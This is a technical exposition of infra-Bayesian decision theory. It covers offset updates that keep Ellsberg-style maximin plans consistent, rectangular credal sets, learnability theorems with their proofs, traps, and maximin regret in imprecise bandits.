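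A pessimistic hypothesis affects the choice of action under a mixture only if some actions do better than others under that hypothesis. Suppose burning fuel guarantees 0.5 under the pessimistic hypothesis and 0.2 under an ordinary one, while acting normally guarantees 0 under the pessimistic hypothesis and 1 under the ordinary one. With a weight of 0.05 on the pessimistic hypothesis, burning fuel is worth 0.215 and acting normally 0.95. The agent would burn its fuel only if that weight were above 0.615. With a union of the two hypotheses, it would always burn the fuel, because burning guarantees at least 0.2 under both, while acting normally guarantees only 0.

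In repeated play, the distributions in these formulas are over whole histories, not single rounds. A hypothesis is therefore drawn from the prior only once, and the agent can learn which one it faces.

### How separate conditioning reverses a plan

Updating on an observation can go wrong if the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and then takes the worst case over the results. A variant of Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows how. One third of the balls are red. The rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the share of black balls, b, is between 0 and 2/3, and the share of yellow is 2/3 − b. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and gets 1 if the bet is correct.

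Before the draw, the plan "bet on black" has probability 2/3 of paying whatever b is, because it pays if the ball is black or yellow. The plan "bet on red" pays if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1 − b. This can be as low as 1/3, because b can be as high as 2/3. The maximin plan is therefore to bet on black.

Now suppose the agent hears "not yellow" and conditions each distribution separately. The probabilities become

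P(red) = (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and P(black) = b/(1/3 + b).

Black has probability 0 in its worst case, b = 0, while red has probability 1/3 in its worst case, b = 2/3. The agent therefore switches to red, which lowers the guarantee of its overall behaviour from 2/3 to 1/3. If it foresaw the switch, it would accept a loss of up to 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

The switch happens because conditioning discards the yellow branch. Before the draw, lowering b made black less likely and yellow more likely by the same amount, so Murphy gained nothing from it. Once the agent ignores the reward for yellow, Murphy can reduce the agent's expected reward by lowering b.

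The same reversal can happen when the agent has partial knowledge of b. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version in which the share of each unknown colour is between 1/4 and 5/12. With the colours as above, the plan to bet on black guarantees 2/3 and the plan to bet on red 7/12. After separate conditioning, the worst cases are 3/7 for black and 4/9 for red, so the agent again switches from black to red.

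Another known rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the original urn, this leaves b = 2/3, so black has probability 2/3 and the agent keeps to its plan. But if yellow pays 0 instead of 1, betting on red guarantees 1/3 before the observation, while betting on black guarantees 0. The agent therefore plans to bet on red, but the rule still switches it to black after the observation.

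After "not yellow" is observed, the remaining choices and rewards are the same in both games, but the best plan was to choose black in one and red in the other. No rule that ignores the reward for yellow can therefore be right in both. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that this also rules out backward induction, where an agent chooses at each point as if the rest of the game were the whole game.

### Keeping the reward from ruled-out branches

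Infra-Bayesianism solves this problem by making each element of a belief a pair (m, c). The measure m gives a weight to each outcome that is still possible, and these weights may add up to less than 1. The offset c is added to the agent's reward whatever the agent does next. At the start, m is a probability distribution and c is 0.

Suppose the agent observes that the outcome lies in a set L. Let g(x) be the reward that its plan would have earned if an outcome x outside L had occurred. The update has two parts:

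1. Keep the weights m(x) for outcomes in L, without rescaling them, and delete the others.
2. Add Σ_{x∉L} m(x)·g(x) to the offset.

If the agent now follows a course of action that earns f(x) for each x in L, its guaranteed value is

min_{(m,c)} [Σ_{x∈L} m(x)·f(x) + c].

In the urn, the pair after "not yellow" has weight 1/3 on red, weight b on black and an offset of (2/3 − b)·1. Betting on black is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent therefore keeps to its plan of betting on black.

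| | Before the draw | After separate conditioning | After the offset update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first and last columns are always identical because the new sum adds the reward f inside L to the reward g outside it. For each original distribution, this sum equals the expected reward of the complete plan, so the minimum over the distributions is also the same. An agent that updates this way is dynamically consistent, meaning it never wants to depart from the plan it rated best.

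Kosoy explained on AXRP that the scale of m represents how likely the current branch was beforehand, while the offset is the expected reward in the branches that didn't happen. She gave counterfactual mugging as an example of why both are necessary. Suppose the coin has landed heads in the version with a prize of 1, a payment of 0.1 and an extra reward of 2 for a wrong guess. Separate conditioning gives a worst case of −0.1 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. With the offset update, the pair for the guess "pays" has weight ½ on the current branch and an offset of ½, the expected prize after tails. The pair for "refuses" has weight ½ and no offset. In the worst case, paying is worth ½ · (−0.1) + ½ = 0.45 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays, as it had planned.

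A set of such pairs, suitably scaled, is an infradistribution. It can also be described as a function that assigns a guaranteed value to each possible reward function, which Kosoy told AXRP she finds more elegant. This function is linear for a single probability distribution and concave for an infradistribution, so an average of several bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. In Ellsberg's example, bets C and D on urn II were worth $40 each, but a combination of half of each is worth $50 for certain.

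### Bayes' rule as a special case

After the update, the agent can rescale its values to make them comparable across hypotheses. Let V_0 be the guaranteed value if every remaining outcome paid 0, and V_1 the guaranteed value if every remaining outcome paid 1. The agent subtracts V_0 from each value and divides by V_1 − V_0, which doesn't change the ranking of its options.

A complete hypothesis has only one distribution μ, so only one pair remains after the update. Then V_0 = c and V_1 = c + μ(L), where μ(L) is the probability of the observation. The rescaled value of f is

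(Σ_{x∈L} μ(x)·f(x) + c − c)/μ(L) = E_μ[f | L],

which is the ordinary conditional expectation. The offset cancels, so a Bayesian can safely forget the branches that didn't happen. If b is known to be 1/3, for instance, both bets on the urn have a value of 2/3 after the update. Here V_0 is 1/3 and V_1 is 1, so the rescaled values are both 1/2.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its weight by that hypothesis's V_1 − V_0, and then normalizes the weights. Under a complete hypothesis, V_1 − V_0 is the probability of the observation, so a prior over complete hypotheses follows Bayes' rule exactly. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four two-lever problems, and their agent's results matched those of a Bayesian agent.

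Under an incomplete hypothesis, V_1 − V_0 measures how much reward is still at stake, and this depends on more than the probability of the observation. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the three-colour urn. The first, Open, is the hypothesis above, with b between 0 and 2/3. The second, Fixed, is complete and sets b to 1/6, so yellow has probability 1/2. The agent then hears "not yellow".

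| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| V_1 − V_0 under Open | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 |
| V_1 − V_0 under Fixed | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 |
| New weight of Open | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Rescaled value of betting on black | 5/9 | 1/5 |
| Rescaled value of betting on red | 4/9 | 4/5 |

The same observation therefore raises the weight of Open in one game and lowers it in the other. These weights keep the agent's choices consistent with its original plan rather than measure how well each hypothesis fits the data.

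If V_1 equals V_0 under some hypothesis, nothing the agent does from now on can change its guarantee under that hypothesis. The hypothesis gets a new weight of 0, and the agent relies on the remaining ones. If V_1 equals V_0 under every hypothesis, the update fails, just as Bayes' rule fails after an observation with probability zero.

### What the update has to know

The offset depends on the reward function. If a yellow ball gives a reward of y, betting on black guarantees 2y/3 and betting on red guarantees 1/3, so black is better exactly when y is above 1/2. The offset can also depend on the agent's plan. Suppose that after a yellow ball the agent would have had to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.2. It should now bet on black if it would have taken the 1, but on red if it would mistakenly have taken the 0.2.

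Because the offsets depend on the reward function, two robots with the same prior and observations but different goals can't share an updated belief. If a designer changes a robot's reward function, the robot has to recompute the offsets from its original hypotheses and full history. Storing an offset takes only one number per pair, but computing it requires estimating the expected reward on every branch that the observation has ruled out.

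An agent can avoid updating if it chooses its whole policy in advance and then follows it. Kosoy noted on AXRP that ordinary credal sets are enough in that case. This is practical only for short problems, because longer ones have too many policies to compare. The offset update is more useful for an agent that works out the details of a branch only when it gets there.

A rule that returned an ordinary credal set after each observation would be simpler. Hanany and Klibanoff found such rules that keep the best plan optimal, but these rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and which ones they keep depends on the options available. In one of their examples, the agent can also hedge, which pays 19/36 whichever of the two remaining colours comes up. The updated set must give the colour with the known share a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow pays 0 but at most 17/36 if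 yellow pays 1, so no single set can satisfy both conditions.

They also prove that no update rule that returns an ordinary credal set can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available plans that agree on the ruled-out branches. The offset update preserves this ranking, but it can do so only because its result isn't an ordinary credal set.

A learning agent has a reason to keep following its original plan after observing "not yellow", even though reward in the yellow branch can no longer help anyone. Its guarantee covers the whole course of play, starting before the first observation, and an agent that repeatedly departs from its plan loses that guarantee. This argument is weaker if the agent has since found a mistake in its original reasoning, because the old plan may not be worth following.

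Hill (2020) argues that the standard formalisations of dynamic consistency are wrong, and that a better one removes the conflict between dynamic consistency and preferences like those of Ellsberg's subjects. A new definition might change which agents count as inconsistent, but in the urn example an agent that ends up betting on red would still guarantee only 1/3, while an agent that bets on black would guarantee 2/3.

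### Restricting the sets instead

Economists have a well-known alternative, which updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule but allows only credal sets for which this is dynamically consistent. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, take dynamic consistency as an axiom and derive "rectangular" sets of priors.

Suppose the agent will learn whether an event E has happened. A set of distributions is rectangular for this event if it contains every combination Murphy can make by taking the probability of E from one distribution in the set, the conditional probabilities given E from another, and those given "not E" from a third. Murphy's choice in one branch then places no limits on his choice in the other. The agent can find the worst case in each branch separately and then the worst probability of E, so it can plan backwards from the end without any offsets.

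The set for the three-colour urn isn't rectangular for "not yellow", because the same number b determines both the chance of yellow and the odds between red and black. To make it rectangular, we would have to let Murphy choose the probability of "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1 and, independently, black's share of that probability from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, although we know that a third of the balls are red. Before the draw, betting on black would guarantee 0 and betting on red 1/3. The agent would plan to bet on red and keep to this plan, but its guarantee would be half of what the original hypothesis offers.

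The restriction changes nothing if Murphy chooses afresh in every round, as in the earlier example of two levers. There, the permitted ranges for the levers' odds are the same after every history, so the set is already rectangular and the agent can condition separately.

Requiring a rectangular set greatly reduces the guaranteed gain if Murphy chooses only once, as with the coin whose unknown bias stays the same for 100 tosses. A rectangular set would have to let Murphy combine one bias on the first toss with the other bias on later tosses. He could then change the bias on every toss, and the guaranteed gain would fall from at least 50.4 to 0. A prior over several incomplete hypotheses usually isn't rectangular either, because Murphy's choices in early rounds affect how much the weights shift later.

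Rectangular sets therefore suit problems where information arrives on a fixed schedule and Murphy controls no lasting unknowns. Hanany and Klibanoff observe that Epstein and Schneider's model excludes events such as "not yellow" in the Ellsberg example, whereas their own rules cover every event that has positive probability under all the distributions.

### Storing a belief as a finite list

A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but a program doesn't have to store them all. Aryal and colleagues keep only the extremal minimal points. Each point is a pair made up of weights and an offset. A pair is minimal if lowering some of its weights or its offset never gives another pair in the set. It is extremal if it isn't a mixture of other minimal pairs. These points are enough to find every worst case, just as the corners of a credal set are enough in a one-off game.

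For the three-colour urn, the list has two entries, one for b = 0 and one for b = 2/3. After "not yellow", with yellow paying 1, they become:

| | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent finds the lowest value in each of the last two columns and picks the bet whose lowest value is higher. The update is linear, so updating a mixture of two pairs gives the same mixture of the updated pairs. No new corners can therefore appear, and the program only has to update the entries already on its list.

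The list can still become long when the program combines hypotheses. A union of ten hypotheses with two points each has at most 20 points, but a weighted mixture of them can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because it takes one point from each hypothesis in every possible combination. The program can avoid this growth by storing the ten hypotheses separately, finding the worst case within each, and taking the weighted sum of the results.

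Each distribution also has to cover entire histories, so the program needs a compact way to store it. For a lever that pays 1 with an unknown but constant probability, Aryal and colleagues store the history as two numbers, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. They store a distribution as a list of possible reward probabilities p_i with weights c_i. The probability of a particular history is then

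Σ_i c_i · p_i^R · (1 − p_i)^(N−R).

Suppose the distribution gives equal weight to p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, and the lever has given a reward twice in three pulls. The two terms are proportional to 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 and 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, so the weights become 0.3 and 0.7. The predicted probability of a reward on the next pull is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. With several levers, the program keeps a separate pair of counts and a separate list for each. This works only if pulling one lever gives no information about the others.

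The program handles only finite sets of outcomes and small numbers of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states and large hypothesis classes to future work.

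## Proving that a learner reaches the maximin value

A consistent update rule keeps an agent on the plan it rated best at the start, but that plan may still earn little if the agent doesn't know which of its hypotheses are true. We need a theorem that links the agent's actual reward to the maximin values of the true hypotheses.

### What it means to learn an incomplete hypothesis

An agent learns an incomplete hypothesis if, whenever the environment satisfies it, the agent's long-run expected reward is at least the hypothesis's maximin value. The agent doesn't have to find out how the environment settles what the hypothesis leaves open.

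To make "long-run" precise, we discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

U_γ = (1 − γ) · (r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …),

where r_t is the reward in round t. The weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first ten rounds carry 9.6% of the total weight, and with γ = 0.999 they carry 1.0%. As γ approaches 1, any fixed period of learning therefore costs the agent almost nothing.

Let V_γ(M) be the maximin value of hypothesis M when the agent cares about U_γ. The shortfall of a policy π on M is

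D_γ(π, M) = V_γ(M) − min_{e ∈ M} E_{π,e}[U_γ],

where e ranges over the environments consistent with M. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that D_γ(π_γ, M) goes to 0 for every M in the class as γ approaches 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the same definition for complete hypotheses and calls it "non-anytime", because the policy may change with γ. No policy in the family has to be optimal for any hypothesis.

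If the true environment e is consistent with M, the definition gives

E_{π_γ,e}[U_γ] ≥ V_γ(M) − D_γ(π_γ, M).

This holds for every true hypothesis in the class, so the one with the highest maximin value sets the guarantee.

For example, in the earlier betting game on a sequence of bits, the hypothesis Even says that every even-numbered bit is 0, and its value is about 0.5 per round. The hypothesis Skewed adds that each odd-numbered bit is independently 1 with probability 0.75. A bet on 1 in an odd round then gains 0.5 on average, so the value of Skewed is about 0.75 per round. Whenever Skewed is true, Even is also true.

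No policy is maximin for both, because the best policy under Even passes in the odd rounds. But one family of policies can learn both. The agent always bets on 0 in the even rounds. In the odd rounds it bets on 1 until the running total of those bets falls to −10, and then it passes. If only Even is true, the agent loses at most 10 in the odd rounds, which is 0.01 after discounting with γ = 0.999. If Skewed is true, the probability that the running total ever reaches −10 is (0.25/0.75)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Both shortfalls go to 0 if the limit of 10 grows slowly as γ approaches 1.

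The definition is about reward rather than which policy the agent ends up with. Kosoy explained why in a comment on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. She had considered requiring a learner to converge to an optimal policy for the true hypothesis, but dropped the idea because two hypotheses can be true at once without sharing an optimal policy.

### The forecasting theorem

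Kosoy's early post on minimax forecasting proves a result of this kind for a single agent whose discounting stays fixed. Its assumptions are:

- The agent's actions don't influence the observations, so an environment is just a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations.
- The agent sees every observation, whatever it does.
- Rewards are bounded, and the reward in round t has a weight w_t. The weights have a finite sum.
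- The prior gives the credal set H a probability p above 0. H′ is the weighted mixture of all the other hypotheses.
- The agent follows a policy π* that is maximin for the whole mixture, p·H + (1 − p)·H′. The policy may be mixed.

Suppose the true distribution μ belongs to H. Write x_n for the first n observations and U(π, μ) for the expected total reward of policy π. Let v(x_n) be the highest total that the agent could guarantee against every distribution in H if it followed π* until x_n occurred and could then choose a new continuation. Finally, let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and G_n the total weight of all rounds after round n. The theorem states that, with probability 1,

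max(v(x_n) − U(π*, μ), 0) / (R · μ(x_n) · G_n) → 0 as n grows.

Kosoy's version leaves out the constant R, which doesn't affect the limit.

The denominator is the most that a change of behaviour after x_n could add to the expected total under μ. Suppose the odd bits are fair tosses and the weights are those of U_γ with γ = 0.9. A particular history of ten rounds has probability 1/32, and the later rounds have a combined weight of 0.35. With rewards between −1 and 1, even the worst play after that history lowers the expected total by only 2 × 0.35/32 = 0.022. Dividing by the denominator makes the theorem about the fraction of the remaining stake that the agent gives up. Without it, the theorem would hold for every agent, however badly it played, because the amount at stake shrinks to zero as n grows.

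### The proof

The proof first replaces H′ with a single worst-case distribution ν*, which the minimax theorem allows when policies may be mixed. The policy π* is still maximin for the mixture of H and ν*.

Now compare π* with a policy τ that copies it until x_n occurs and then switches to the continuation that guarantees v(x_n). Since π* is the best policy for the mixture,

p · min_{H} U(π*, ·) + (1 − p) · U(π*, ν*) ≥ p · v(x_n) + (1 − p) · U(τ, ν*).

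The minimum over H is at most U(π*, μ), because μ is in H. Write s for v(x_n) − U(π*, μ), the reward that the agent gives up. Then

p · s ≤ (1 − p) · [U(π*, ν*) − U(τ, ν*)].

So the agent gives up reward under the true hypothesis only if doing so gains it reward under ν*. The remaining step is to show that this gain soon becomes too small to justify the loss.

Let L_n = ν*(x_n)/μ(x_n) be the likelihood ratio of ν* to the truth. If the observations come from μ, the expected next value of this ratio never exceeds its current value. By a standard convergence theorem, L_n then converges with probability 1 to a finite limit, which is either zero or positive.

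**The ratio goes to zero.** The policies π* and τ differ only after x_n, so their rewards under ν* differ by at most R · ν*(x_n) · G_n. Putting this into the inequality and dividing by the stake gives

s / (R · μ(x_n) · G_n) ≤ L_n · (1 − p)/p,

which goes to zero with L_n. A small prior weight p makes the bound larger but doesn't stop it from shrinking.

**The ratio stays positive.** By the theorem on the merging of opinions, the forecasts of ν* then converge to those of μ. Let d_n be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any future event after x_n. Under μ, the policy τ earns at least s more than π*. Since ν* gives nearly the same forecasts, τ would also do better under ν*, apart from an error that depends on d_n:

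U(π*, ν*) − U(τ, ν*) ≤ −L_n · s + 2R · ν*(x_n) · G_n · d_n.

If s is positive, the inequality above requires the right-hand side to be positive too, so

s / (R · μ(x_n) · G_n) ≤ 2·d_n,

which also goes to zero. In this case the agent may never find out whether H or ν* is the better description. It doesn't need to, because a continuation that does well under ν* also does well under the truth.

This proof doesn't work for pure strategies. Without the minimax theorem, Murphy's worst choice from H′ could differ for every history length n, and there would be no single ratio whose limit we could study.

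### The even bits again

Suppose the prior gives weight 0.05 to the hypothesis Even, 0.05 to Tosses and 0.9 to Ones. Under both Tosses and Ones, the odd bits are fair tosses. The even bits are 0 under Tosses, while under Ones each even bit is 1 with probability 0.75.

The agent passes in the odd rounds because no bet there has a positive expected gain under Tosses or Ones, and under Even, Murphy controls the odd bits. In the even rounds, the agent compares the gain from betting on 0 under Even and Tosses with the loss under Ones. The amounts below include the prior weights and apply when all earlier even bits were 0.

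| Round | Gain under Even and Tosses | Loss under Ones | Agent bets on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.113 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.25² × 0.5 = 0.028 | 0 |

If the even bits are all 0, the agent loses its bets in rounds 2 and 4 and wins every even round from round 6 onwards.

The two cases of the proof correspond to two ways the odd bits might arise. ν* is the weighted average of Tosses and Ones. If the odd bits follow a fixed sequence that the agent can't compute, μ assigns the actual history probability 1, while ν* assigns it a probability that falls by at least half every two rounds. The ratio of ν*'s probability to μ's goes to zero, and the bound on the agent's relative loss is 0.032 after 10 rounds and 0.001 after 20. If the odd bits are fair tosses, the ratio settles at 1/19, because Tosses is true and makes up that share of ν*.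 But after 10 rounds Ones accounts for only 1.7% of ν*'s forecast, so the bound is about 0.035.

However, the theorem is weaker than it looks when Murphy can prevent the history x_n from occurring. A bad agent that always bets on 1 in the even rounds would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion. If this agent corrected its bets after one particular history, Murphy could choose a different first odd bit, so the correction would never take effect and the guarantee would not rise. The quantity v(x_n) is therefore no higher than what the agent already earns.

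We can close this gap for the even bits by applying the proof to an event instead of a single history, which Kosoy's lemmas allow. Let the event be that the first k even bits are all 0. Every distribution in Even gives it probability 1, so Murphy can't avoid it, while Ones gives it probability 1/4^k. If the agent switched to the right bets after this event, it could lose something only under Ones, so its plan gives up at most 0.9/(0.05 × 4^k) of the remaining stake under Even. For k = 5 this is 1.8%.

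### Exploration

When actions influence observations, an agent can make perfect forecasts and still act badly. Suppose lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Under the hypothesis Good, lever 2 gives a reward with probability at least 0.9, and under Bad it never does. An agent that only pulls lever 1 will always predict its own observations correctly, but the likelihood ratio between Good and Bad never changes. The merging of forecasts applies only to what happens under the agent's own policy, so the part of the proof that relies on it fails.

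The agent therefore has to explore, and whether it wants to depends on γ. Suppose the prior gives Good a weight of 0.1, and consider trying lever 2 once, staying with it if it pays and returning to lever 1 if it doesn't. Compared with always pulling lever 1, this changes the agent's guaranteed value by

0.1 · [0.4·(1 − γ) + 0.36·γ] − 0.9 · 0.5·(1 − γ),

which is positive if γ is above 0.92. A less patient agent has no reason to try lever 2, even if Good is true. This is why the definition of learnability lets γ approach 1.

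Learnability also tells us when an agent with a prior will succeed. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and the prior gives each of them a positive weight, then the policies that are maximin for the prior learn the class. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls such a prior non-dogmatic and states the result for complete hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel had already proved it for incomplete ones in their series on infra-Bayesianism. The proof has three steps:

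1. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has a shortfall that goes to zero on every hypothesis. Shortfalls are bounded and the weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of the shortfalls also goes to zero.
2. The maximin policy for the prior has the highest weighted average of guaranteed values. It therefore has the lowest average shortfall of any policy, and this goes to zero too.
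3. The shortfall on a single hypothesis is at most the average divided by that hypothesis's weight. With an average of 0.001 and a weight of 0.05, it is at most 0.02.

The result doesn't make such a policy easy to find. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that computing the best policy for a prior is usually intractable, so theorems that apply to any policy with a low shortfall are preferable.

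### A learnable class

The simplest learnable class consists of hypotheses that apply the same map M from actions to credal sets in every round, as in the examples with levers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that such a class is always learnable with a policy that doesn't use the hypotheses. The agent usually plays the action with the best average reward so far, and it tries the others less and less often but never stops trying them.

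Let a* be the action with the highest worst-case expected reward, V(M). Whenever the agent plays a*, its expected reward is at least V(M), whatever Murphy has done before. By the law of large numbers, the average reward of a* can't stay below V(M) by any fixed margin. If another action's average drops below that of a*, the agent switches away from that action. The actions it chooses outside its exploratory rounds therefore have averages of about V(M) or more, and the exploratory rounds become too rare to affect the long-run average reward.

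Murphy can't beat this policy by making an action look good and then making it worse. In the earlier example of two levers with a maximin value of 0.4, Murphy could let lever 1 give an average reward of 0.7 for 1,000 pulls and then lower it to 0.3, while lever 2 gives 0.4. The agent needs about 3,000 more pulls before lever 1's overall average falls to 0.4 and it switches. By then it has collected 700 + 900 = 1,600 in 4,000 pulls, or 0.4 per pull, because the extra reward from the first 1,000 pulls makes up for the shortfall in the next 3,000.

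*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also reports, without its proof, a theorem of Kosoy's about hypotheses with finitely many states, where the agent may not be able to see the current state. The theorem requires the hypotheses to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

### Traps

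A class can be unlearnable if the agent can make an irreversible mistake. One such class consists of HeavenHell, where going left first leads to heaven forever, and its reversed version. Each has a value of 1. If the agent goes left first with probability q, its shortfall is 1 − q in HeavenHell and q in the reversed version. The two shortfalls add up to 1 for every γ, so at least one is always 0.5 or more. No policy can therefore learn both, although each is learnable on its own.

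A long punishment isn't necessarily a trap, because if it ends, the loss it causes disappears as γ approaches 1. If a wrong first step leads to 100 rounds without reward, the learner loses up to 0.63 with γ = 0.99 but only 0.01 with γ = 0.9999.

For the same reason, the hypotheses have to stay fixed while γ changes. Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.3, while a slow lever gives nothing for its first N pulls. After that, the slow lever gives 1 on every pull under one hypothesis and still nothing under the other. If N is 500, a patient agent loses little by testing the slow lever. But if N is 0.5/(1 − γ), it grows with the agent's patience. The agent then loses about 0.12 by testing the lever if it never gives a reward, and about 0.31 by ignoring it if it does, however close γ is to 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar example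 to explain why a hypothesis can't limit the agent's average loss over its whole discounted lifetime.

Incomplete hypotheses don't solve the problem of traps. A designer could merge HeavenHell and its reverse into one hypothesis that lets Murphy choose which direction leads to heaven. If Murphy can foresee the agent's action, the maximin value of this hypothesis is 0. Every policy then has a shortfall of 0, so the hypothesis is trivially learnable, but learning it guarantees only a value of 0.

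### Which version has a proof

Kosoy's note on Murphy claims that an agent that learns an incomplete hypothesis converges to its maximin value in pure strategies. The note doesn't prove this, and neither does the forecasting theorem, because it uses mixed policies and excludes environments that respond to the agent.

| Result | Setting | Policies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax forecasting | Actions don't influence observations | Mixed | Proved, for fixed discounting |
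| Note on Murphy | Environments with predictors | Pure | Asserted |
| Kosoy and Appel's result on priors | Any countable learnable class | Pure | Proved, as γ approaches 1 |
| Best average with exploration | Same map M in every round | Pure is enough | Proved, as γ approaches 1 |
| Communicating hypotheses | Finitely many states | Not specified | Stated without proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* |

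Pure policies are enough for the best-average rule because the agent can explore on a fixed timetable, for example in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Murphy gains nothing from knowing the timetable, since he already sees each action before choosing. The regret bounds in Kosoy's 2024 thesis also assume that Murphy chooses after seeing the agent's action.

Together, the best-average rule and the result on priors prove the pure version for repeated counterfactual mugging. We treat a whole round as one action, either "pay if asked" or "refuse if asked". The credal set for each action contains the outcomes of both of Murphy's guesses, including the reward when the guess is wrong. As before, paying guarantees 0.45 and refusing guarantees 0. Every round has the same rules, so the hypothesis belongs to a learnable class. Now suppose an agent has a pure maximin policy for any non-dogmatic prior over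 a countable class of this kind. If it plays against an Omega that always predicts it correctly, it earns at least 0.45 per round in the limit.

Kosoy's original version of counterfactual mugging, with separate states for Murphy's guess and the coin, doesn't meet the communicating condition. If Murphy always guesses "refuses", the agent can never reach the states that follow a guess of "pays". Kosoy has since written that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the agent can always force a return to the initial state. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because every round ends in that state.

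## Learning by trial in repeated choices without states

Playing the action with the best average so far reaches the maximin value in the long run, but this result gives no bound on how long that takes. The rule also requires trying every action, which is impossible if there are infinitely many, as with the possible durations of a traffic light. Bandit theory addresses both problems in the simplest setting where an agent learns by trial.

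### Three kinds of regret

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one action, called an arm, in each of N rounds and receives a reward. The agent's regret is a benchmark minus the reward it collects, and the benchmark depends on what we assume about the rewards.

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, and the benchmark is N times the expected reward of the best arm. The standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often, and it pulls the arm with the highest score. With k arms, UCB's regret grows as √(kN), up to logarithmic factors. For rewards between −1 and 1, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below √(kN)/10.

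In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner's total reward is compared with that of the best single arm in hindsight.

Kosoy defines an imprecise bandit, in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, Murphy sees the arm and picks a distribution from its credal set. The benchmark is the maximin value of a true hypothesis M, which gives the maximin regret

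N · V(M) − E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N].

A bound on this regret has to hold for everything Murphy can do within M. This regret is unrelated to Savage's minimax regret rule, despite the similar name.

Suppose arm 1 has an expected reward of at least 0.6 and arm 2 at least 0.4. In each of 1,000 rounds, Murphy gives 0.6 on arm 1 and 0.9 on arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 1 collects 600. Its regret is 300 by the stochastic or hindsight benchmark, but its maximin regret is 0. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has a maximin regret of −300.

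The choice of benchmark also affects what an agent learns. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) considers rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, moves towards always playing rock, which gains 0.4 per round on average. An agent that aims for the value of the game learns to play all three equally often. Its average gain against this opponent is zero, and remains zero if the opponent switches to paper.

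Maximin regret is a weaker standard than regret in hindsight, because low regret in hindsight implies low maximin regret. The best arm under M has an expected reward of at least V(M) in every round, and the best arm in hindsight does at least as well. With few arms, an agent can achieve low regret in hindsight, so it doesn't need the weaker standard. But if one arm in a million gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.5, an agent with 1,000 rounds will probably never find the good one, and its regret in hindsight will be about 500.

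Adversarial algorithms can handle infinitely many arms if the reward in each round is, for example, a linear function of the arm. But in the traffic example, drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a red light lasts longer than some threshold, so the reward can jump. Kosoy's approach requires only that the credal sets depend on the arm in a regular way, and Murphy can make the reward as irregular as he likes within those sets.

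### Optimistic about the hypothesis, pessimistic within it

UCB follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Kosoy applies to whole hypotheses. The agent picks the hypothesis with the highest maximin value among those the data have not ruled out, and plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the chosen one has a value at least as high. So either the agent earns at least the true maximin value, or its average reward is lower than the chosen hypothesis allows and it can rule that hypothesis out.

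Suppose an agent has two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and two hypotheses about them. Under M₁, the expected reward in every round is at least 0.6 for arm 1 and at least 0.4 for arm 2. Under M₂, these bounds are swapped. Both hypotheses have a maximin value of 0.6, so the agent breaks the tie by starting with M₁ and arm 1. It tracks its shortfall, which is 0.6 times the number of rounds played, minus the reward collected. When the shortfall reaches ½√(N ln N), the agent drops M₁ and pulls arm 2 from then on.

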